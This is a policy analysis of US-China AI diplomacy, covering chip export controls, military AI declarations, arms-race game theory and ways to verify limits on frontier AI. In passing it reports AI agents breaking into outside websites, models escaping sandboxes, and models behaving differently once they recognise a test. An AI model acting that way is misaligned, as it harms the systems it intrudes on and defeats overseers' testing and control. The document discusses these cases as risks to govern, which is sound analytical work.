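The rule took legal effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Bessent's department had therefore helped draft the restrictions while he was seeking Chinese cooperation on safety, which Chinese officials could take as bad faith. It also means that Bessent, who is best placed to trade a change in the rule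 for something else, knows its details. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

Renting matters because China cannot make enough chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), another Epoch AI analysis, estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives an even lower estimate, in which Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. The two estimates are far apart, but under either one, Chinese developers would depend on foreign hardware for years. Memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the high-speed memory that China will make for it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia.

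Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States, less than two and a half times as much. Huawei's Horinger data center trails Colossus 2 by a much wider margin, mainly because of its chips rather than its electricity supply. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, attribute Huawei's lag to American export controls and expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

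China has filled part of the gap by renting computing power from foreign data centers. In October the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. On that forecast, made before the November rule, the rented capacity would nearly match the sale of three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations opposed. H200s calculate about as fast as H100s, and the council warned that selling China that many would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

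The H200 is still the most advanced chip that China may buy with a licence. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had placed few orders because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that licensed chips were still not moving. This is odd for a country very short of computing power. The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants to guarantee customers for Huawei and fears that Washington could cut off the H200 later. If so, permission to buy second-rate chips is worth little to China in a negotiation. It would want the best chips or the machines that make them, which Congress is least likely to release.

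The controls change American incentives too. They already limit Chinese AI without restricting American developers or requiring China's agreement, so a mutual limit would have to offer Washington something better. Commercial bargaining has also made the controls' purpose less clear. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick once said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales so that China would resume shipments of critical materials. That exchange gives Beijing reason to think it could bargain for chips again, and it may withhold concessions on AI until Washington offers chips in return.

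### Does a lead make Washington more willing to bargain?

The United States has an obvious reason to refuse limits because it is ahead and would give up more than China if both stopped. Chip controls already slow China, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to get worse as models demand more computing power. An American official who believed that forecast would see no reason to hurry, because each year of waiting would improve the terms Washington could get.

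The opposite argument is that a country in the lead can accept limits because it has time to spare. A company six months ahead of its rival, for example, can spend two months on testing and still finish first. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* proposes that the United States pursue both its lead and cooperation on shared dangers, and suggests that Trump's taste for bilateral deals may create openings. The lead may also shrink. Everlyn and colleagues place Chinese models "at the frontier of the global model race" despite the shortage of chips, which implies that an advantage in hardware does not produce an equal advantage in AI. If Chinese developers are going to catch up, Washington could get better terms now than later.

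The history of nuclear arms control gives the pessimists some support. A country that is ahead seems willing to propose limits, but it tends to propose terms its rival cannot accept. In 1946, the United States alone had the atomic bomb and offered to place it under international control, but it would hand over its weapons only after inspections had begun elsewhere. The Soviet Union refused to be inspected first. The two countries did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet force had roughly caught up.

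The American lead in AI probably makes Washington more willing to share warnings and less willing to accept a cap. In autumn 2026, for example, it proposed an alert system for AI incidents, which would not weaken its lead, but refused guardrails and tightened the chip rules. A Chinese breakthrough could reverse these preferences, though it might also frighten Congress into forbidding any deal.

### What the two countries have signed on military AI

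Most governments that discuss military AI do so at the UN and at a series of conferences called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. None of the texts below is binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
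| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, November 2025 (committee vote) | Voted against | Abstained |
| REAIM statement, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Biden administration drafted the political declaration and persuaded nearly 60 countries to support it. Those countries pledged to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, to test systems thoroughly, and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The administration removed that sentence before the final version appeared in November 2023, a year before Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle in Lima.

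China says that countries should settle questions about autonomous weapons at the UN, but this preference explains only some of its refusals. China could reasonably object that an American declaration was not a neutral document. That objection does not apply to the UN resolution of December 2023, which only expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States and 151 other countries voted for the resolution, and China abstained.

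China supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons in principle. In 2018 its diplomats in Geneva backed a ban on using them, but not on developing them. They then defined the banned weapon by five features: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns to do things its makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would fall outside the definition. The ban would therefore not affect most of what the PLA is building.

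Xi's calls for human control are compatible with all of this because he hasn't said how much control he means or over what. When other countries have tried to define this in writing, as in Seoul and A Coruña, China has attended but not signed. The one clear exception is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which was short, bilateral and free of detail.

The United States wrote or supported every text in the table from Biden's term, but under Trump it has rejected the last two. Chinese negotiators can conclude that an American signature may last only until the next election. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a statement that a human must remain responsible for AI weapons and that armies should test them and train their users. The Shenzhen understanding is a little surprising because nine months earlier Trump's officials had declined to endorse a similar principle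 alongside America's allies.

### Reasons to accept limits

Both governments have selfish reasons to want some restraint. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development. China could make the same argument. How far those interests require an agreement varies by danger.

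An army can prevent many accidents without a treaty, such as those during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries that relied heavily on automation shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Generals want weapons that work, so they have good reason to test them. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake whatever the other does, and describes binding, enforceable agreements as probably impossible for now. But a country's own precautions don't protect it from the other side's accidents. If a Chinese drone fires on an American ship by mistake, careful testing in the United States will not have helped, and each government would want to have been told beforehand what the other's machines might do.

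Misuse by third parties gives the two governments more to agree about. Terrorists or criminals could use AI to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid in either country, and neither government would benefit. But a rule to prevent this would affect the two AI industries differently. Many leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and alter them, and Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads. Washington would want to restrict the release of dangerous open models, which are one of China's best means of winning support abroad. In defense of open models, Beijing can cite the experience of Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's models hacked his firm in the summer of 2026, and he told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models kept them from helping his team defend itself. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

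Loss of control is the danger that most requires an agreement between the two governments. During 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites, including an Australian government portal, and other labs reported similar incidents. An agent that escapes its developer's control can do damage in any country, so a government cannot protect its people by restraining only its own companies. The two leaders may agree on this more than their policies suggest. Xi asked in July how security can be ensured once algorithms take part in decisions, and Trump told his audience in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it".

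The two governments, and officials within each, may disagree about how urgent limits on AI are. Asialink describes views ranging from the expectation that AI will spread over decades, like most technologies, to the expectation of superintelligence within a few years. An official who expects AI to take decades can postpone a burdensome limit and learn more first. One who expects superintelligence soon has much more reason both to want a limit and to fear what would happen if the other side signed it and kept going.

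## Could either side trust and check a limit on AI?

The fear that a rival will sign a limit and then break it can block an agreement even when both governments want one. Political scientists studied that fear long before AI, and engineers have recently begun to design ways to check what data centers do. Their work suggests that governments could eventually check compliance with a limit on the largest training runs, but that a rule about human control of weapons would depend mostly on trust.

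### Why rivals may reject a limit that both want

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of the problem. No world government enforces promises, so each country looks after its own safety, and many of the steps that make it safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. This security dilemma can arise even between two countries that both want to be left alone.

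In a simple example, Washington and Beijing each choose between holding back on AI and racing. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. The numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on how much a side would gain by racing alone.

| What the other side does | Holding back pays | Racing pays, if the prize for racing alone is 4 | Racing pays, if the prize is 2 |
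|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Races | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a prize of 4, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

With a prize of 2, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one half, so each side needs to believe that the other is more likely than not to keep its word.

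Jervis thought the dilemma depends most on how much a country would lose by being cheated. In the Stag Hunt, if the payoff for holding back alone were 0.8 instead of 0, a 17 per cent chance that the other side would hold back would be enough to make holding back the better choice. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued on these grounds that the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while the programme's supporters thought that would be catastrophic.

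Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt, because winning could be disastrous for the winner too. Other researchers model it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The disagreement is about what happens after someone wins. A leader who expects to control a superintelligence would value winning at 4, while one who expects it to escape everyone's control would value winning at 2 or less.

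If the game is a Stag Hunt, talks such as the AI Dialogue could achieve a lot. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought that two governments would easily reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. He was more worried about commitment problems, in which both sides prefer a bargain but at least one would have a reason to break it. In his example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can make a promise that the other should believe.

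The two explanations call for different remedies. In the usual account of the security dilemma, governments are unsure of each other's motives, so getting to know each other may help. Fearon's problem would remain even if Trump and Xi knew each other's motives perfectly. Repeated dealings would not solve it either, because a side that has been destroyed cannot retaliate in the next round. A tariff truce is easier to sustain, since a government that catches the other cheating can restore its own tariffs. If a secret AI project could bring a permanent advantage, the other side might never get the chance to respond.

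### How much detection is enough?

Inspectors can partly replace an enforcer. In the harder case, racing alone is worth 4. Suppose the honest side catches a cheat with probability *q* and starts racing again, so the cheat gets only 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, on average, while honesty is worth 3. Cheating is therefore worth less than honesty when the chance of detection is above one third.

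This is a low bar, but it assumes that the victim responds to every violation it detects. NIPP, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically hesitates to respond because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP, 2026). If Washington responded to only half of the violations it detected, the chance of detection would have to exceed two thirds. If it responded to fewer than a third, even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

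The response must also come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI in more detail, also using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if the leader stopped. A 32 per cent chance of detection within those 12 months is enough to deter the follower, but if it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that thought a single success would be fatal would insist on a much higher chance of detection.

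The available time also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips while their models stay the same:

| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

When inspectors have less time to find a cheat, they must look harder, which costs more. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months.

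Gan chose the payoffs and assumed that computing power doubles every six months, so these dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a pause in training would last longer if it also slowed data center construction. It also gives some reason to doubt that China will accept limits once it has caught up, because countries that are nearly equal have less time to detect each other's cheating.

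### Showing enough but not too much

Arms control is rare, which is surprising if a modest chance of detection can deter cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating cannot explain this, since a government could always remove that fear by letting inspectors in. They argue that a government refuses because inspectors would see more than whether it was complying.

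In one model, a state may secretly arm while another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building the right weapons, than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

In the payoff example, inspections needed at least a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating. If any access that gave inspectors more than a one-in-four chance also let them steal a country's best AI models, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

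They find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France wanted them so it could watch Germany. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without permission.

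The trade-off is harsher for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or kept near other secrets. Most of these descriptions fit AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how civilian uses of a technology complicate agreements to limit its military uses. The difficulty depends on how easily inspectors can tell the two apart and how widely each country uses the technology. The same chips can be used to design a medicine or plan a cyberattack, and both economies increasingly depend on them. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is therefore unlikely to succeed, though this leaves room for limits on particular uses.

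China probably has more to lose from inspections, because its government keeps more secrets. Inspectors at a Chinese data center might learn how short of chips it is or which security agencies use it. Coe and Vaynman would expect inspections of American data centers to be safer, because private companies own most of them. But these data centers also hold the files that make up the most capable American models, and the faster the Pentagon adopts those models, the more military secrets a commercial data center will contain.

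Better technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a tool that makes an agreement easier to monitor may also make it easier to spy on the other side. The most useful tools for monitoring AI would reveal only a narrow fact, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals for checking a limit on frontier AI start with chips, because developers need thousands of them and few factories can make them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors would have to confirm both that declared data centers are being used as their owners say and that nobody is running an undeclared one.

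| Method | What it could detect | How a cheat could evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centers, mainly from their cooling equipment | Build smaller sites or disguise them as factories | Works now for large sites |
| Power monitoring | A heavy electrical load that hardly varies | Generate power off the grid, or hide among other heavy users | Possible now with access to utility records |
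| Chip registry | New chips that never reach a declared site | Use older, untracked chips or smuggle new ones | Feasible, but needs access to factories |
| On-chip records | What a chip has been running | Tamper with the chip or its design | Basic features exist; not yet secure against a government |
| Network taps and sensors | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Make forbidden work look like permitted work | Needs years of development and testing |
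| Inspection of training records | False statements about a declared run | Fake the records or leave the run out | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Use a small, loyal team | Could start within about a year |
| National intelligence | Secret projects, purchases and hiring | Tight secrecy | In use, with uncertain results |

Satellites work well for finding large data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports a test in which image-classification software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts powers roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre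 shipping container.

A site's power use is only weak evidence that it is a data center. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A secret site could also generate its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts and notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

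*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding 100,000 chips under the sea would be technically feasible for a government but very awkward, because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. An ordinary industrial building would be a much easier hiding place, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined government might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult.

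A registry would narrow the search by following each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Three companies make most of the high-speed memory that leading chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. But the registry would miss chips that already exist. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain untraced after further work. Their analysis also doesn't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest political question. China makes its own AI chips, so Washington would need a way to watch Huawei's suppliers, and Beijing would want the same access to Nvidia's.

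A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the method as non-invasive and possible to build with existing technology. It also suggests testing such tools on export controls before using them in an international agreement. This would help engineers, but Beijing may distrust a device first used to keep chips out of China.

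### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data center would not know what to look for. At a nuclear plant, they can measure how enriched the uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that forbidden computing leaves no such physical trace.

Security features built into a chip can prevent it from running unapproved software and log what it does. Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of how a chip is used. But China would have to trust that an American company had not hidden a back door in the chip, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Governments might also need to replace chips that are not secure enough.

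Equipment outside the chip avoids some of these problems, because both sides can examine it and attach it to existing machines. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange during training. A simpler sensor measures how much power the chips use, from which inspectors can estimate how much computing took place. If the declared work accounts for only 80 per cent of that computing, the owner has to explain the rest. This works only if inspectors can estimate the total accurately, and the owner might still disguise forbidden training as permitted work.

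Inspectors could also check the training records. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals and keeps a log of the data and code used in between. Inspectors load one copy, repeat a short stretch of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next copy. They need to repeat only a few stretches, chosen at random, which limits the computing needed. Researchers still need ways to spot data and code designed to fool the test, and the records don't reveal training runs that the developer never declared.

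Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until much more work is done. The methods could reinforce one another, since a government that got past the check on the chip would still have to get past the power meter.

A deal between two countries would probably use their own inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found that bilateral treaties in its database did so 95 per cent of the time. For 13 years, for example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left. Good AI inspectors would be harder to hire, because international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at an AI company may earn $500,000 to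 $3 million.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can reveal a secret project too small for a satellite to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills relevant to frontier AI. An agreement could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

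These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government could choose a small team for its loyalty and keep its members from travelling. It could also coach them before interviews, and lie detectors are too unreliable to show whether they are lying. A Chinese engineer would probably face more personal risk for talking than an American one, so Beijing might learn more from such a programme than Washington would.

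A government can spy without permission, but the evidence is hard to use because publishing it may expose the source, and the accused government can deny everything. Inspections at short notice could settle some of these disputes. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them anywhere in a member country, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever demanded one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that governments tend not to demand them when a great power protects the suspect, and in a US-China deal the suspect would itself be a great power.

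### Why a cap on computing power wears out

Even a perfectly enforced cap would become weaker as developers learned to do more with the same computing power. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did about as well on many standard tests but took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, less than a tenth as many. A cap of 10²⁵ calculations would have forbidden the Llama model but allowed V3.

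Governments could lower the cap every year or two, but a lower cap would be harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would forbid training runs above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The next table shows how long a secret site would take to reach each limit, assuming that an H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and never stops.

| Calculations | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
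|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A violator would need nearly 10,000 chips to break a cap of 10²⁶ operations within a year, and satellites have a fair chance of finding a site that large if it isn't disguised. Breaking a cap of 10²⁵ would take only about 1,000 chips, and the site could be mistaken for a supermarket. Newer chips make detection harder because they do more work with the same electricity.

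Governments might therefore try to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every group of eight chips. Scher considers 28 ways to check a ban on research, including resident auditors and AI programs that read a company's code for signs of forbidden work. Several would expose the secrets that companies and governments most want to protect. AI systems that do research make checking a ban harder, because anyone can copy them and they do not report violations.

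The erosion may be slower under an agreement. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances help only at large scale, so secret researchers would still need a big computer to test their ideas. A legal ban would also deter investors and most researchers. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A cap on computing power looks most useful as a way to gain a few years, and its value would depend on how the two governments used them.

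### Why human control is harder to check

Arms control inspectors have usually been able to measure a physical difference between banned and permitted weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains.

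No instrument could show in the same way whether a person has to approve an attack. Two drones that look identical might differ only in a software setting that makes one wait for an order. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* notes that a software update can change what a military system does without visibly changing the equipment. An inspector who found the setting switched on one day would not know whether it was still on the next.

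An army could also remove a requirement for human approval in minutes, whereas a secret training run takes months and thousands of chips, which gives the other side some chance to notice. The army would have the strongest reason to remove the requirement during a war, when no inspectors would be present.

The two governments would first have to agree on what they were checking. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports that countries have no shared definition of "human control" or of a "human in the loop". The Shenzhen understanding, at least as Bessent described it, does not provide one. The narrower Lima statement is clearer, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, there is no simple way to verify promises of human control over nuclear weapons.

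CSET's *AI Verification* suggests a partial solution in which inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon that use force. The weapon complies if those parts contain no AI chip and receive no commands from one, even if other parts use AI. Inspectors could then protect the software against later changes. This might work for a missile launcher but is less suited to a drone that needs AI to recognise its target. In either case, foreign inspectors would have to look inside a working weapon.

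Special chips might do some of the inspectors' work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would let a powerful model run only on approved machines, so that a country could show it had not secretly moved a civilian model into its weapons. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses putting the chips into drones to confirm how the drones will behave. It calls the idea quite speculative and warns that an army could end the checks at any time. Each side might still continue them as long as the other could respond by ending its own.

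Limiting things that outsiders can see may be more practical. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) suggests rules on the size, weight or payload of weapons that use AI. For example, a limit on the payload of unmanned aircraft would reduce the damage if one attacked by mistake, though it would not keep a human in charge.

### Agreements that nobody inspects

Some important agreements have held without inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Washington and Moscow relied on their own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance with the 1972 treaty on missile defence and both agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Treaties against landmines and cluster bombs have no formal inspections. The superpowers also held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs during the Cold War, although they had no agreement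 to do so.

Lamberth and Scharre, like Schelling, attribute restraint to the fear of a response in kind. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other.

But a government can answer a violation only if it notices one, and most of these cases involved things that were hard to hide, such as missile silos. Even then, an accident could be mistaken for a decision. Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War until German aircraft strayed off course and hit London in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An AI weapon that fired by mistake could cause a promise of human control to collapse in the same way. Restraint has also been easiest for weapons that were not especially useful, and both armies expect AI to be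 very useful.

The Cold War treaties also made spying easier. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and sensors, and seven that forbade concealment, all of them in bilateral treaties. A similar promise not to disguise large data centers would let each government monitor the other's with satellites it already has, and neither would have to open a building to inspectors. The satellites would reveal little about small sites and nothing about software.

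For anything more ambitious, the two countries would have to start work before agreeing on a limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that checking large-scale AI development could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons was, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would need to develop ways of checking chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly. Neither step requires Washington and Beijing to trust each other first, though each government would have to let the other examine the equipment.

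## Which agreements are within reach?

Washington and Beijing could plausibly agree within months on a working AI incident channel, a limited exchange of testing methods and some rules for drones. A cap on frontier AI is out of reach for now. The table compares six proposals by whether both sides gain, whether a breach would be detectable, and whether either side must give up a military advantage.

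| Proposal | Do both sides gain? | Would a breach show? | Military advantage given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working AI incident channel | Yes | Yes, once the incident comes to light | Almost none |
| Exchange of testing methods | Yes, if both bring something useful | Partly; each side can judge what it receives | Little, if weapons tests stay out |
| Joint action against criminals and terrorists | Yes | Seldom; a government can say it found nothing | Little |
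| Promise not to attack nuclear command systems | Yes | Seldom before a war | A wartime option, especially for the United States |
| Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft | Yes | Yes for distance and collisions, no for human approval | Some freedom to harass |
| Cap or pause on frontier AI | Disputed | Yes for large sites, no for small ones | The American lead |

### Sharing tests and stopping criminals

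Bessent has already said he expects the two governments to compare how they test models before release. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes much the same. Its list of subjects starts with cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which are awkward places to start because the tests themselves could help someone build a weapon.

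Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offers a better starting point in remarks reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He suggests comparing how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. He also asked how to build "sandboxes", the sealed computer environments used for testing, that actually contain a model. Better sandboxes would not give either military a weapon, and a model that escaped from a Chinese sandbox could hurt Americans.

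A laboratory that knew the exact questions in a test could train its model to pass, so the two sides would have to share their testing methods but keep the questions secret. Some methods would be easy to share. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that commercial testing practices are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a classified programme. But governments would learn least from material that is already public.

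The political disagreements may be harder to resolve than the technical problems. Bessent said in May that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then take them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese officials are unlikely to attend a dialogue to receive American rules. Each country also makes accusations about the other's products. Tsinghua CISS notes that a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned Claude internally. The exchange would have a better chance if it avoided judging particular products.

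The two governments describe the danger of misuse by criminals and terrorists in nearly the same words. Bessent said in May that the talks should make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in *Bessent*, awesomecapital, 2026). Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, warns that small groups could gain abilities once confined to state laboratories. The American side planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

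Biology is the most promising subject for an agreement. Both governments could require companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, as some companies in each country already do voluntarily. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, because the Chinese officials Washington asked to stop a hacking group might be its customers. US prosecutors have charged Chinese hackers who, they say, worked both for the state and for their own profit.

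### Nuclear command systems and drones

Three members of the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have proposed protecting nuclear command, control and communications, the networks through which leaders detect an attack and give orders. Their promises differ in an important way:

- Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy early in the Biden administration, wants each government to pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other's networks. His comments appear in Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.
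- Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only a human should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on them, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).
- Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to attack them autonomously.

Under Sisson's or Jiang's rule, a general could still order the attack. Kahl's rule would forbid any attack that used AI, whoever ordered it, so it would rule out more attacks as hackers came to rely on AI.

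Both countries would gain, because a government that loses contact with its nuclear forces may assume the worst. But breaches would be hard to notice, since hostile code can sit in a network for years and code planted for spying looks much like code planted for sabotage. Nuclear networks also overlap with conventional ones. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, notes in the Brookings paper that many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both nuclear and conventional missions. An American commander who promised to spare China's nuclear links might also have to spare links that guide conventional missiles toward American ships.

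The two governments therefore seem unlikely to agree on more than a general pledge like the Lima statement. Such a pledge would still give a president a reason to ask, before approving a cyber operation, whether the operation might touch those networks. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed handing the subject of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. They could try to agree on which systems to protect, although an enemy could also use a detailed list to choose targets.

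Rules for drones look more practical. The existing air and sea rules rely heavily on crews talking to each other by radio. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the Americans were trying to recover it, and China returned it five days later. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Nobody died in either case, which is probably partly why crews take more liberties with drones.

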